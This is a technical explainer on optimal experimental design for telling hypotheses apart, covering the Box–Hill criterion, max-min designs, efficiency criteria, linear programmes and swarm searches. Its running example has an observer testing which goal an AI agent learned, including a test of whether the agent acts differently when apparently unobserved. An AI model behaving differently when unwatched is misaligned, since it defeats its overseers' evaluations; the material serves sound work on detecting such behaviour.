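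Each test in the running example singles out one goal. The test's score is P · (1 − P) for that goal, times a symmetric KL divergence of 3.516 nats for tests A and C and 0.081 nats for test B.

| Test | Goal it singles out | Prior of that goal | Box–Hill score D | Exact information R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coin moved | Goal 2 | 0.39 | 0.836 | 0.352 |
| B: yellow decoy | Goal 3 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
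| C: apparently unobserved | Goal 4 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

The observer runs test A first and leaves goal 4 untested for now. Tests A and C have the same divergence, so the gap between 0.836 and 0.035 comes entirely from the priors. Goal 4 would need a prior of about 28% for test C to come first. The exact information gives the same ranking, so replacing the upper bound with R would not get goal 4 tested sooner here.

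### When the upper bound misleads

A yes-or-no outcome can provide at most ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information, so test A's score of 0.836 is more than any such test could provide. Goals 1 and 2 contribute 0.686 of it. Meeter and colleagues thought it strange to maximise an upper bound on the information rather than a lower one, though they noted that the bound gets sharper as one hypothesis becomes nearly certain. The gap between D and R does shrink in that case, but only because both approach zero. For test C, D stays about twice R however small the probability of goal 4 becomes.

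D is close to 2R whenever the hypotheses make similar predictions, and a constant factor of two would not affect the choice of test. The ranking can go wrong when some predictions are extreme, because the symmetric KL divergence grows without limit as one goal's predicted chance approaches zero, while R stays below ln 2. Meeter and colleagues warn that a large divergence can then outweigh a small product of probabilities and lead the experimenter to test hypotheses that the data have almost ruled out.

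A modified version of the running example shows this. Suppose goal 4 has a probability of only 0.1%, and an agent with that goal takes the coin in test C once in a million runs instead of once in ten. Test C then scores 0.014, twice as much as test B, even though its exact information is lower (0.0023 nats, compared with 0.0039 for test B). The loose bound gives extra weight to the dangerous goal here, but it would give the same extra weight to a harmless goal with an equally extreme prediction.

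Simulations suggest that the looseness matters more when there are many hypotheses. *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) compared designs for deciding which of two random processes had produced the data. The study used the Box–Hill bound for one design and a second approximation for another:

R ≈ −Σ_i P_i · ln Σ_j P_j · exp(−KL(i, j))

For designs of 5 to 50 observations, the two approaches' success rates in picking the right process never differed by more than two percentage points. In the 2017 doctoral thesis *Numerical Aspects of Uncertainty in the Design of Optimal Experiments*, Hoffmann compared seven criteria on many problems and found the usual Box–Hill approximation "surprisingly inefficient", particularly with three or more models. Two criteria that Hoffmann had designed to avoid overestimating the information were among the most efficient.

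The second approximation uses the same KL divergences as Box–Hill but cannot exceed the entropy of the current probabilities. With yes-or-no outcomes it can exceed R, although the 2022 study describes it as a lower bound. For test A it gives 0.512 nats, while the exact value of R is 0.352 and Box–Hill gives 0.836. It corrects the ranking in the modified example, giving 0.007 for test B and 0.003 for test C.

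### How updating brings neglected goals back

The observer recalculates the probabilities after each run, which partly makes up for the initial neglect of goal 4. The next table shows how the scores change if the agent takes the coin every time.

| Run | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.836 | 0.007 | 0.035 | A |
| 2 | 0.218 | 0.011 | 0.053 | A |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.056 | C |
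| 4 | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.006 | A |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.006 | B |

Two coins in test A reduce the probability of goal 2 from 39% to 0.8%. Little remains to learn about that goal, so test C now scores highest and the observer checks goal 4 on the third run. If the agent had missed the coin then, the probability of goal 4 would have risen to 13% and test C would have scored 0.396, so the observer would have repeated it. Because the agent takes the coin, the probability of goal 4 falls to about 0.2%, and by the fifth run the yellow decoy comes first.

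The order of tests B and C depends on how probable goal 4 is once test A has ruled out goal 2. Goals 1 and 3 are then at odds of 5 to 1, and test B scores about 0.011. Test C scores higher if the probability of goal 4 is then above about 0.3%, which corresponds to a prior of about 0.2%. Below that, the observer runs test B first to separate goals 1 and 3, which are nearly indistinguishable.

The delay can be long. Suppose goal 4 has a probability of 0.1% at that stage and the agent has goal 1. The observer then needs about 35 runs of the decoy, on average, before goal 3 becomes improbable enough for test C to come first. An observer with a budget of 30 runs might never test goal 4.

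Updating may also fail to separate hypotheses that make nearly the same predictions, even after hundreds of observations. Sidik simulated a sequential procedure based on this criterion with six nested polynomial models. In one set of simulations, the true curve was 0.5x + 0.1x⁴, which a quadratic closely approximates over the experiment's range of x. After 500 observations, the probabilities strongly favoured a model of lower degree than the true one. Sidik could not tell whether more observations would have corrected this.

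An observer who has to choose all the tests in advance can't adjust the choice by updating after each run. KL divergences add up over independent runs, so the Box–Hill score of 30 planned runs is the sum of their individual scores. The score is highest, at 25.1 nats, when all 30 runs use test A, although the observer's total uncertainty is only 0.990 nats. Those runs actually provide at most 0.669 nats of information, because test A can show only whether the agent has goal 2. Moving five runs to test C would increase the actual information but lower the Box–Hill score to 21.1 nats.

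### Duplicate hypotheses and the variance of the predictions

If the pair score is the squared difference, weighting each pair by its product of probabilities gives a familiar quantity:

Σ_{i<j} P_i · P_j · (m_i − m_j)² = Σ_i P_i · (m_i − m̄)²

The average prediction m̄ is Σ P_i · m_i, so the right-hand side is the variance of the predictions across the hypotheses. Expanding the squares shows that both sides equal Σ P_i · m_i² − m̄². In the running example, the variances are 0.152 for test A, 0.0009 for test B and 0.0063 for test C, which rank the tests in the same order as the Box–Hill scores.

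Listing a hypothesis twice therefore makes no difference, provided the two copies split its prior between them. With equal weights on all pairs, splitting goal 2 into two versions sent every run to test A. With probability weights, each version has a prior of 0.195 and the variance in test A is still 0.152. The same holds for the KL form of the criterion, because the two copies have zero divergence from each other and their weights in every other comparison add up to the weight of the original.

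An observer who gives every goal on the list an equal prior loses this protection. Adding a second version of goal 2 then raises the total prior probability of that goal's behaviour from one quarter to two fifths.

### Published criticisms and replies

The variance identity also explains an objection that Michalik and colleagues made in 2010. They argued that Box–Hill favors tests in which the predictions form clusters, with large gaps between the clusters and almost no difference within them. Suppose four equally probable hypotheses predict 0, 0, 1 and 1 in one test, and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in another. The variance of the predictions is 0.25 in the first test and 0.139 in the second. Whenever the two tests have equal noise, the criterion therefore scores the first higher, even though it cannot separate the hypotheses within each cluster.

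Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, report Buzzi-Ferraris's reply that separating groups of models completely can be more useful than separating all of them partially. Which test is better depends on the noise. With very precise measurements, one run of the second test identifies the hypothesis and provides 1.386 nats, twice as much as the first test can. When the noise is large compared with the differences, the exact information is roughly proportional to the variance, so the first test is better. Olofsson and colleagues give an example consistent with this, comparing Box–Hill with their own criterion, which measures how far apart all the predicted distributions are. At low noise their criterion favoured conditions that separated four models from one another, but as the noise increased its optimum moved towards the clustered predictions that Box–Hill had preferred throughout.

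Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti had objected to the probabilities themselves in 1983, because the same observations in a different order can produce different final probabilities. This can happen when the experimenter refits the models' parameters after each observation without recalculating the earlier updates. If each hypothesis makes fixed predictions, the order doesn't matter, because Bayes' rule multiplies the same numbers either way. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti proposed a criterion that gives every pair the same weight, and they discarded models that fitted the data badly. With equal weights, goal 4's low probability no longer reduces its influence on the choice of test, but duplicates affect the result again.

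Discarding badly fitting models addresses another weakness of Box and Hill's analysis. Atkinson (1970) notes in *Tests for Discrimination Between Models* that the analysis assumes one of the models is true. Suppose the agent has a fifth goal that isn't on the observer's list, and takes the coin in only 10 of 20 runs of test B. Every listed goal predicts at least 16 coins on average. Goal 3 predicts the fewest, so its probability rises from 10% to 97%, although an agent with goal 3 would take 10 or fewer coins only about 0.3% of the time. The probabilities only compare the listed goals with one another, so the observer needs a separate check of whether any of them fits.

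A more basic objection applies to both the exact information and the upper bound. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) points out that, even with two hypotheses, expected entropy can favour one design when another always gives a better chance of reaching the right conclusion. An alternative is to minimise the probability of choosing the wrong hypothesis, which is the Bayes risk when all errors are equally serious. *Optimal Experiment Campaigns under Uncertainty Minimizing Bayes Risk* (Chachuat, Sandrin and Pantelides) uses an upper bound on this risk to plan several experiments at once.

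In the running example, the Bayes risk after a single run gives even less weight to goal 4 than Box–Hill does. Before any test, the observer's best guess is goal 1, which is wrong half the time. One run of test A reduces the chance of error to about 20%, but one run of test B or C leaves it at 50% because goal 1 remains the best guess whatever the agent does.

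## Maximising the separation of the worst-separated pair

Under a max-min criterion, a design's score is its smallest pair score, so a high score for an easy pair cannot make up for a low score elsewhere. Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a criterion of this kind in their second 1975 paper, *Optimal Design: Experiments for Discriminating Between Several Models* (Biometrika 62, pages 289–303). Braess and Dette cite this paper as 1975a, but Dette and colleagues cite it as 1975b.

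### One favoured hypothesis, or every pair

As in the two-model case, Atkinson and Fedorov take one model as true, say model 1, and choose the design that maximises

min over j ≥ 2 of T_1j(w)

T_1j(w) is again the T-criterion for model 1 against rival j. With k models there are k − 1 comparisons, and only the closest rival determines the score.

Kuczewski (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Discrimination between Models of Dynamic Systems*, applies the criterion to a chemical reaction in which substance A turns into B and B into C. In the true model both steps are reversible, and its rivals are three simpler models. The best design measures the concentrations at three times, with 60% of the measurements at the last. Under this design, the rival in which only the first step is reversible scores 0.0106, the rival with no reversible step scores 0.0117, and the rival with an extra direct route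 from A to C scores 0.2965. Because a single rival is closest, the design is also the T-optimal design for the true model against that rival alone. The other two rivals score higher even though no measurements were chosen specifically to separate them from the true model. The problem is more complicated when several rivals tie for closest, as in the running example.

The experimenter has to decide which model to treat as true. If one model contains another as a special case, the larger one is the natural choice. If the smaller one were treated as true, the larger could match it perfectly and every design would score zero. The choice is unclear when no model contains another, which is why Braess and Dette turned to a weighted average. An experimenter can instead take the minimum over all the pairs.

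The version with one favoured hypothesis suits an observer who mainly wants to know whether an agent has its intended goal. The design then separates that goal from every alternative, but may not separate the alternatives from one another. An observer who favours no hypothesis, or who would respond differently to different wrong goals, needs the version that considers all pairs.

In the running example, the two versions give the same design if goal 1 is the favourite. The scores for the pairs that include goal 1 are 0.64a, 0.01b and 0.64c. Each of the other three scores is a sum of two of these, so the smallest of all six is always one of the first three. Other favourites give very different designs. If goal 2 is the favourite, the best design puts every run in test A and scores 0.64, but it cannot tell goals 1, 3 and 4 apart.

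A theorem about error rates supports the version over all pairs. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) covers the case where an experimenter fixes all the tests in advance and then picks the most likely hypothesis. As the number of runs N grows, the chance of a wrong choice falls roughly like exp(−βN). The paper proves that the largest possible β is a max-min over all pairs, where the pair score is Chernoff information, a relative of the KL divergence. The chance of confusing any pair falls exponentially, and after enough runs the pair with the slowest fall accounts for nearly all the remaining errors. The prior probabilities do not affect β, so the best shares in the long run are the same however improbable a goal is.

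However, reaching the long run can take hundreds of runs. The largest β in the running example is about 0.0097, so exp(−βN) is still 0.75 after 30 runs and takes about 470 runs to fall to 0.01. An observer with a small budget therefore can't use the theorem to justify ignoring the priors.

### The problem as a linear programme

When every goal predicts fixed chances, the pair scores are weighted sums of the shares. The observer can then find the max-min design by solving a linear programme, which is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear:

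maximise t

subject to Σ w(x) · [m_i(x) − m_j(x)]² ≥ t for every pair i, j

with w(x) ≥ 0 for every test and Σ w(x) = 1

The unknowns are the shares w(x) and the number t. Each pair has a constraint requiring its score to be at least t, so maximising t maximises the smallest score. *Optimum design accounting for the global nonlinear behavior of the model* (2013) derives a programme of the same form for a different design criterion, and notes that standard methods solve even large versions easily.

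The running example is small enough to solve by hand. Only the three pairs with goal 1 matter, and each of their scores depends on a different test. If one of the three were higher than the others, the observer could raise the smallest score by moving runs away from that test. At the optimum the three are therefore equal:

0.64a = 0.01b = 0.64c

The max-min design gives test B 64 times as many runs as test A or test C. The shares are 1/66 for A, 64/66 for B and 1/66 for C, or about 1.5%, 97% and 1.5%, and the smallest score is 0.0097. Nearly all the runs therefore go to distinguishing "get the coin" from "get any round yellow object".

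This result hardly depends on the choice of pair score. Test B gets 96.0% of the runs with KL divergences for the case where goal 1 is true, and 96.2% with Chernoff information.

Shares this uneven are hard to round when the budget is small. With 30 runs, 1.5% is less than half a run, so rounding to the nearest whole number would leave tests A and C with no runs and reduce the smallest score to zero. The best whole-number design gives 28 runs to test B and one each to A and C. If goal 1 is true, the average evidence from these runs turns even odds into about 2.8 to 1 against goal 3 and 5.8 to 1 against goals 2 and 4. If the observer instead made 22 runs of B and four each of A and C, the odds against goal 3 would fall slightly, to 2.2 to 1, but the odds against goals 2 and 4 would rise to about 1,100 to 1. This second design is still worse under the max-min criterion because its smallest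 score is lower.

An observer can also fix the required separation and minimise the effort needed to reach it. In *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles*, Ding, Harirchi and colleagues (2017) do this for a self-driving car that must work out what another driver intends at an intersection or during a lane change. They look for the sequence of manoeuvres that takes the least effort while making the predictions of every pair of intention models differ by at least a set threshold at some moment. Their guarantee holds for any noise within stated limits, whereas a pair score describes only the average.

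In the running example, reaching average odds of 100 to 1 against every rival of goal 1 takes the 132 runs calculated earlier, nearly all of them in test B.

### A game against an opponent who picks the pair

The same linear programme describes a zero-sum game. One player chooses a test and an opponent chooses a pair of goals, without seeing each other's choices. The first player then receives the squared difference between the two goals' predictions for that test. If the first player chooses at random, the probability of each test corresponds to its share in the design. The opponent can also choose at random, assigning a probability to each pair.

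John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a game has a value, which is an average score that the first player can guarantee and the opponent can keep the first player from exceeding. This value is the max-min score. The opponent's best probabilities are the least favourable weights, which make the best achievable weighted average of the pair scores as small as possible.

In the running example, the opponent picks goals 1 and 3 with probability 64/66, or about 97%, and picks goals 1 and 2 or goals 1 and 4 with probability 1/66 each. If the opponent always picked goals 1 and 3, the first player would always choose test B and receive 0.01. Because the opponent occasionally picks the other two pairs, the first player must keep some runs in tests A and C, which reduces the payoff to 0.0097. Separating goals 2 and 4 from goal 1 therefore lowers the score for the hard pair by only 3%.

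The weights also prove that the design is optimal. Under any weights, the max-min value cannot exceed the largest score of a single test, because a weighted average is never smaller than the smallest pair score in it. With the opponent's weights, each test scores 0.64/66, or 0.0097. The smallest pair score of the 97% design is exactly that, so no design can do better. Kuczewski gives the same check for rivals with free parameters, where the weights apply only to the rivals tied for closest.

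But the weights alone do not determine the design, because all three tests score the same under them. Every design therefore has the same weighted average of 0.0097, including one that puts all the runs in test A. An observer who used these weights in an averaged criterion would still need the equal-score condition to find the shares.

### Adding pairs only as needed

With 1,000 goals there are 499,500 pairs, and each pair adds a constraint to the linear programme. Few of them affect the answer. If there are m tests, the opponent always has a best strategy that uses at most m pairs, so with 20 tests at most 20 of the 499,500 constraints are needed to fix the value. The observer doesn't know in advance which ones they are, but can find them step by step:

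1. Solve the linear programme with only a few of the pairs.
2. Compute the score of every pair under the resulting design.
3. If the worst-separated pair scores less than t, add its constraint and solve again.
4. Stop when the smallest score is equal to t, or close enough to it.

The second step is easy even for a long list. With 20 tests, one pass over all the pairs takes about ten million multiplications.

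Suppose the observer starts the running example with only one pair, goals 1 and 2. The best design puts every run in test A, and t is 0.64. Three of the other pairs score zero under this design, and the observer adds one of them, goals 1 and 3. The new design gives 1/65 of the runs to test A and the rest to test B, with t = 0.00985. The pair of goals 1 and 4 now scores zero, so the observer adds it too, which produces the 97% design with t = 0.00970. No pair scores less than that, so the calculation ends after using three of the six pairs.

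At every round, t is an upper limit on the true max-min value because some constraints are missing. The current design's smallest score over all pairs is a lower limit because that design achieves it. An observer who stops early therefore knows the most a better design could gain.

The same procedure handles rivals with free parameters. Each possible value of a rival's parameters adds a constraint, so there are infinitely many constraints. In each round, the computer adds only the one for the value that brings the rival's predictions closest to the true model's under the current design. Kuczewski proves that this procedure ends after finitely many rounds for any positive tolerance. It also works when two parameter values bring the predictions equally close, in which case Atkinson and Fedorov's exchange algorithm may fail to converge. *Practical aspects of the virtual noise convex optimum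 design approach* (2025) describes a related method for maximising any concave criterion, in which each round adds the criterion's tangent plane at the latest design as another upper bound.

### Why a longer list never raises the value

Adding a goal to the list can never raise the max-min value. The new goal adds pairs, which cannot raise any design's smallest score, so the largest of these smallest scores cannot rise either. In the running example, the value is 0.64 with only goals 1 and 2 on the list. Adding goal 4 lowers it to 0.32, and adding goal 3 lowers it to 0.0097.

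Adding a goal can instead raise the best average. With only goals 1 and 3, the best average is 0.01. If the observer adds goal 2 and weights the three pairs equally, it rises to 0.43, although goals 1 and 3 are no easier to separate.

The max-min value therefore depends heavily on how carefully the observer has searched for alternative goals. A high value may only mean that the list of goals is short, and it doesn't guarantee that the tests will separate a missing goal from the listed ones. Adding one goal can also change the whole design. Before the observer thinks of goal 3, the best design splits the runs evenly between tests A and C, but once goal 3 is added, those two tests together get 3% of the runs.

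### When the hard pair deserves the runs

Whether 97% is too much for one pair depends on what the observer will do with the answer. Suppose the agent will later work among round yellow objects that it must leave alone. The observer then has to know whether the agent has goal 1 or goal 3, and telling these two goals apart takes many runs however the pair scores are combined.

A better test can raise the max-min value. If the observer makes the decoy more tempting, so that an agent with goal 3 takes the coin with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, the squared difference rises from 0.01 to 0.16. Test B's share of the runs then falls to two thirds, and the max-min value rises to 0.107, 11 times its previous value. When one pair needs nearly all the runs, the observer should try to invent a new test for that pair before starting the experiment.

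Suppose the agent will never meet any round yellow object except a coin. Goals 1 and 3 then lead to the same behaviour in use, and the 97% is wasted. If the observer drops the constraint for that pair, the best design divides the runs evenly between tests A and C, and the smallest remaining score is 0.32, or 33 times the earlier value. Merging the two goals has the same effect. The predictions in the linear programme don't depend on whether the difference between goals 1 and 3 matters, so the observer has to judge that. Rescaling each score by the best possible score for its pair also moves runs away from test B, but it does so whether or not the pair matters. *Optimal designs for discriminating between dose-response models in toxicology studies* (2010) uses this rescaled version and finds a design with 68–85% efficiency for the pairs of models it compares.

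The criterion fails when two goals make identical predictions in every available test. In the running example, "reach the right-hand end" and "reach the wall at the right-hand end" are such a pair. Their score is zero under every design, so the smallest score over all pairs is always zero and all designs tie for best. A program would return an arbitrary design, which might put every run in test B.

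If the squared difference between goals 1 and 3 in test B shrank from 0.01 to 0.001, the test's share would rise from 97% to 99.7%. The share approaches 100% as the difference approaches zero, but at exactly zero every allocation scores the same under the criterion. The observer should therefore check for identical pairs first, and either find a test that separates them or remove their constraints. In the approach of Ding and colleagues, the problem is obvious because no sequence of manoeuvres can meet the threshold for an identical pair, so the calculation has no solution.

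Hypotheses that allow for error can overlap in the same way. In *Robust Discrimination Designs*, Wiens lets each of two curves deviate from its formula by a limited amount and chooses the design that maximises the smallest divergence over all such deviations. The two limits must add up to less than the distance between the curves given by the formulas, or both hypotheses could include the same curve and the smallest divergence would be zero. Limits small enough to prevent this still allow deviations that reduce the power. In one example with 20 observations, the power was 0.73 when both formulas were exactly right and 0.54 under the worst deviations that one set of limits allowed.

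### Smoothing the minimum

The minimum has kinks wherever two pairs tie for the smallest score, and optimisation methods that rely on slopes have trouble there. Kuczewski replaces it with a smooth approximation. For k scores v₁, ..., v_k and a positive number λ, this is

f_λ(v) = −λ · ln Σ exp(−v_i / λ)

The approximation is never above the true minimum or more than λ · ln k below it. Its slope with respect to each score is a weight proportional to exp(−v_i / λ), so an extra run counts most for the pairs with the lowest scores. Almost all the weight goes to the smallest score when λ is close to zero. As λ becomes very large, the weights become nearly equal and the criterion behaves like a plain average.

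With a finite list of goals, the observer can find the exact answer with the linear programme and doesn't need smoothing. But smoothing also changes the design, as the table shows for all six pairs in the running example.

| λ | Test A | Test B | Test C | Smallest pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 1.5% | 97.0% | 1.5% | 0.0097 |
| 0.001 | 2.1% | 95.7% | 2.1% | 0.0096 |
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 83.3% | 8.4% | 0.0083 |
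| 0.1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

With λ = 0.01, the smallest score is 14% lower than the best possible, but goals 2 and 4 are each about 5.5 times as well separated from goal 1. Out of 30 runs, tests A and C each get two or three instead of one. That may be a sensible compromise, but the observer must choose λ in relation to the scores. Once λ exceeds about 0.066, test B gets no runs, because the criterion is then so close to an average that it gives too little weight to a pair whose score can never exceed 0.01.

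Smoothing also helps choose a design when the list contains an identical pair. That pair adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum under every design, so the other pairs determine which design is best. As λ approaches zero, the best smoothed design approaches a max-min design for the pairs that some test can separate. If the pair of goals 1 and 3 is among them, test B again gets about 97% of the runs.

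## Max-min on relative efficiency, and its equivalence to a weighted average

In the running example, the max-min design puts 97% of the runs in test B because even the best possible score for comparing goals 1 and 3 is very low. *Maximin and Bayesian optimal designs for regression models* (Dette, Haines and Imhof, 2003) describes the extreme form of this problem. If one comparison has the lowest score under every possible design, maximising the smallest score gives the best design for that comparison, regardless of the others. The usual remedy is to maximise the smallest efficiency instead.

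### The minimum-efficiency criterion

If T_i(w) is the score of design w for comparison i and T_i* is the best possible score, the efficiency is

Eff_i(w) = T_i(w) / T_i*

An efficiency of 0.5 means that the experimenter needs twice as many runs as with the best design for that comparison. The minimum-efficiency criterion selects the design that maximises

min over i of Eff_i(w)

Tommasi, Martín-Martín and López-Fidalgo proposed this criterion for KL scores. Their version, which Tommasi presents in the 2024 lecture, compares each rival model with an extended model that contains all the rivals as special cases. An observer with a list of goals can instead compare every pair of goals.

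The experimenter first has to find T_i* for each comparison, which is a separate design problem if the rivals have free parameters. For goals with fixed predictions, T_i* is the largest squared difference between the two goals' predictions in any test.

The best design always has at least two comparisons tied for the lowest efficiency. If only one were lowest, its efficiency would be below 100%, since the others would be higher and none can exceed 100%. The experimenter could then raise it by moving a few runs towards the design that is best for that comparison. With raw scores, the best design can have a single lowest comparison, as in Kuczewski's chemical example.

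### The equivalence theorem

The best design always has a tie, so it lies at a kink of the minimum, where the usual optimality check does not apply directly. López-Fidalgo and Tommasi note in *Optimal experimental design for model selection* that an equivalence theorem still works, but "an annoying auxiliary probability measure has to be found". This measure is a set of weights on the comparisons.

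Tommasi, Rodríguez-Díaz and López-Fidalgo (2023), in *An equivalence theorem for design optimality with respect to a multi-objective criterion*, prove a general version. A design w has the largest possible minimum efficiency if and only if there are weights π_i such that:

- the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1;
- only comparisons tied for the lowest efficiency under w have positive weights;
- w maximises the weighted average Σ π_i · Eff_i.

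A design w that meets the three conditions is optimal for the same reason as with raw scores. Any design's smallest efficiency is at most the weighted average of its efficiencies. That average is largest for w, where it equals the smallest efficiency, so no other design can have a higher smallest efficiency than w.

Conversely, suppose w is the best design. Then no shift of runs can raise all the tied efficiencies at once, because that would raise the minimum. A minimax argument like the one for the zero-sum game then shows that there is some weighting of the tied comparisons under which no shift raises the average.

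The theorem holds for any set of concave criteria, including ones that don't measure separation, so an experimenter could combine efficiencies for telling models apart with efficiencies for estimating their parameters.

The weights may still leave several designs tied, as they did for raw scores. Dette, Haines and Imhof prove that, with the same weights, the max-min design also maximises the weighted product of the efficiencies. In the running example, every design has the same weighted average, but only one maximises the weighted product.

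The same paper gives a way to approach the max-min design without knowing the weights. The experimenter maximises the power mean

[(1/K) · Σ Eff_i(w)^q]^(1/q)

for K comparisons and increasingly negative values of q. The lowest efficiencies count for more and more as q falls, and if the resulting designs converge, their limit is a max-min design. In the running example with all six pairs, the limit as q approaches zero is the product criterion, which gives tests A, B and C about 42%, 17% and 42% of the runs. The shares are about 37%, 25% and 37% for q = −1, and 34%, 32% and 34% for q = −10. They converge to one third each.

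### Recovering the weights from a finished design

A computer search may return a design without any weights. To check it, the experimenter needs to know how moving runs to each test would change each efficiency. Let d_i(x) be the difference in test x between the assumed true model and the best-fitting version of rival i, measured in the same way as T_i. The rate of change is then

g_i(x) = d_i(x) / T_i* − Eff_i(w)

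At a max-min design, the weighted sum of these rates must be zero in every test that receives runs. Tommasi and colleagues therefore recover the weights by least squares:

1. Find the comparisons tied for the lowest efficiency, and give all others a weight of zero.
2. Choose the remaining weights to minimise the sum, over all the tests in use, of [Σ π_i · g_i(x)]².
3. Reject the design if this minimum is clearly above zero.
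4. Otherwise, check that Σ π_i · g_i(x) is at most zero in every available test, including the unused ones.

An example from laboratory immunoassays, which measure the concentration of a substance, shows why the check is useful. The aim was to estimate the four parameters of a response curve, each with its own efficiency. One candidate design had efficiencies of 0.573, 0.478, 0.588 and 0.478. Two efficiencies tied for lowest and the others were higher, as the theorem requires. But even the best weights, 0.608 and 0.392, left a sum of squares of 3.547, so the design could not be optimal. The search then found a design with efficiencies of 0.596, 0.497, 0.497 and 0.497. Its weights were 0, 0.493, 0.054 and 0.453, and the sum of squares was 0.0007, which is zero apart from rounding.

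Tommasi and colleagues also checked a design from *Optimal designs for discriminating between dose-response models in toxicology studies*. It was found in 2010 by a numerical search that did not prove it was optimal. Its efficiencies for four pairs of models were 0.705, 0.682, 0.871 and 0.682. The two pairs at 0.682 received weights of 0.574 and 0.426, and the weighted sum was not above zero at any dose, which confirmed that the design was optimal.

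The comparisons with zero weight in these examples have the highest efficiencies, because runs chosen for the harder comparisons happen to separate them as well. The max-min weights show which comparisons limit the minimum, whereas in an ordinary weighted average the experimenter chooses the weights by how important each comparison is.

### An example with four logistic models

Tommasi's lecture works through the search for three rivals and one extended model, the same models for which an averaged criterion could put every observation at x = 0. Each model predicts a chance of success e^η / (1 + e^η), where η depends on a quantity x between 0 and 1:

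- Rival 1 has η = θ₁x.
- Rival 2 has η = θ₀ + θ₁x.
- Rival 3 has η = θ₁x + θ₂x².
- The extended model, taken as true, has η = 1 + x + x².

With three rivals, the search takes two at a time and looks for weights under which the best design for their average gives them equal efficiencies. It stops if the third rival has a higher efficiency. If no pair works, it requires all three efficiencies to be equal.

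| Rivals in the average | Weights | Best design | Efficiency for rivals 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.598 and 0.402 | 61.1% at 0, 24.6% at 0.345, 14.4% at 1 | 0.628, 0.628, 0.611 |
| 1 and 3 | Any | 100% at 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.408 and 0.592 | 61.8% at 0, 23.9% at 0.362, 14.3% at 1 | 0.633, 0.618, 0.618 |

The search rejects the first design because rival 3 has a lower efficiency than the two rivals in the average. Averaging over rivals 1 and 3 gives the single-point design again, so the search rejects that too. Averaging over rivals 2 and 3 gives a design where both have an efficiency of 0.618. Rival 1 has a higher efficiency, 0.633, so this design is optimal by the theorem.

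In practice, the first design would have been almost as good, since its smallest efficiency is 0.611, about 1% below the optimum. The experimenter could have known it was close before trying any other pair, because the best average for rivals 1 and 2 is 0.628. No design can have a minimum above 0.628 for all three rivals, so the first design must reach at least 97% of the optimum.

Searching through subsets soon becomes impractical because each subset requires its own search for weights, and the number of subsets grows quickly. Three rivals have four subsets with two or more members, while ten have 1,013. The older program took about 2,400 seconds for this small example. In a 2023 talk, *Construction Of Maxi-Min Efficiency Designs*, Tommasi, Rodríguez-Díaz and López-Fidalgo still listed an efficient way of finding the weights as future work.

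### Searching with a particle swarm

Chen and colleagues avoid searching for weights by maximising the minimum efficiency directly with a particle swarm. Each particle is a complete design, written as a list of test conditions and their shares. At every step, a particle updates its velocity V and position ξ:

V ← ωV + 2R₁ · (own best − ξ) + 2R₂ · (swarm's best − ξ)

ξ ← ξ + V

The components of R₁ and R₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The inertia ω falls from 0.95 to 0.2 during the first 80% of the steps, so the particles explore widely at first and then settle. The method compares the criterion's values without using its slopes, so kinks don't cause problems.

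To calculate the efficiencies of each design, the program must fit every rival's parameters. Chen and colleagues do this with a quasi-Newton method, which follows slopes, because the misfit varies smoothly with the parameters. In one test, it found the same smallest misfit, 0.001087, in all 100 attempts and took about a millisecond each time. A swarm of 256 particles took 0.6 seconds and averaged 0.001280. An imperfect fit makes a rival look easier to separate than it is.

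With 32 particles and 400 steps, the combined method solved the logistic example in about 86 seconds. It gave efficiencies of 0.634, 0.619 and 0.619 and recovered weights of 0, 0.409 and 0.591, almost the same as before. The time excludes about 21 seconds spent finding the best design for each rival separately. The comparison with 2,400 seconds is also rough, because the older program ran on a laptop and the swarm ran on a Linux server.

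A single run of the swarm can fail badly. For one pair of toxicology models, Chen and colleagues ran their two-model version 50 times. It found the optimal design in 43 runs, but at least one of the other runs returned a design with zero efficiency. The older exchange algorithm never found the exact optimum, but its designs were always at least 89.8% efficient. If a failed search underestimates T_i*, the efficiency for that comparison will be overestimated, and the max-min design may give the comparison too few observations. The experimenter should therefore repeat the search and check both the separate designs and the final one with their equivalence theorems.

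### Five models of a toxic effect

Chen and colleagues applied the method to an experiment on how a chemical, butyl benzyl phthalate, affects the weight of rat fetuses. The original researchers had tested eight daily doses, from 0 to 1,250 mg per kg of body weight, on ten pregnant rats each. Five models could describe the results. The most complex has four parameters and contains the other four models as special cases, so Chen and colleagues assumed it was true, with parameter values fitted to the earlier data.

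Their max-min design uses only four doses: 0, 433, 1,027 and 1,250 mg/kg. It assigns them 21%, 34%, 25% and 20% of the rats, respectively. The table compares its efficiencies with those of the eight-dose design.

| Rival model | Eight-dose design | Max-min design | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No effect of dose | 53.40% | 77.47% | 0.493 |
| 2. Exponential decline towards zero | 57.19% | 77.47% | 0.000 |
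| 3. Decline towards zero with an adjustable shape | 55.15% | 77.47% | 0.183 |
| 4. Exponential decline towards an adjustable level | 57.19% | 77.47% | 0.324 |

A design's power depends on the number of observations times its score, so about 60 rats under the max-min design would separate the true model from every rival at least as well as 80 rats did under the original design. The whole calculation, including the separate design for each rival, took about ten minutes.

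Rival 2 has zero weight even though its efficiency is tied for lowest. It is redundant because it has the same efficiency as rival 4 under all the normal-error designs that Chen and colleagues report. Rival 2 is rival 4 with its adjustable level set to zero, and the equal efficiencies suggest that rival 4 fits the true model best at that level. Any design that separates rival 4 from the true model would then separate rival 2 from it equally well.

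The result barely depends on the type of measurement error. With lognormal errors and KL scores, the best design has an efficiency of 76.78% for all four comparisons, and the weights are 0.504, 0.001, 0.145 and 0.350. The design for normal errors still has efficiencies of at least 73% when the errors are lognormal.

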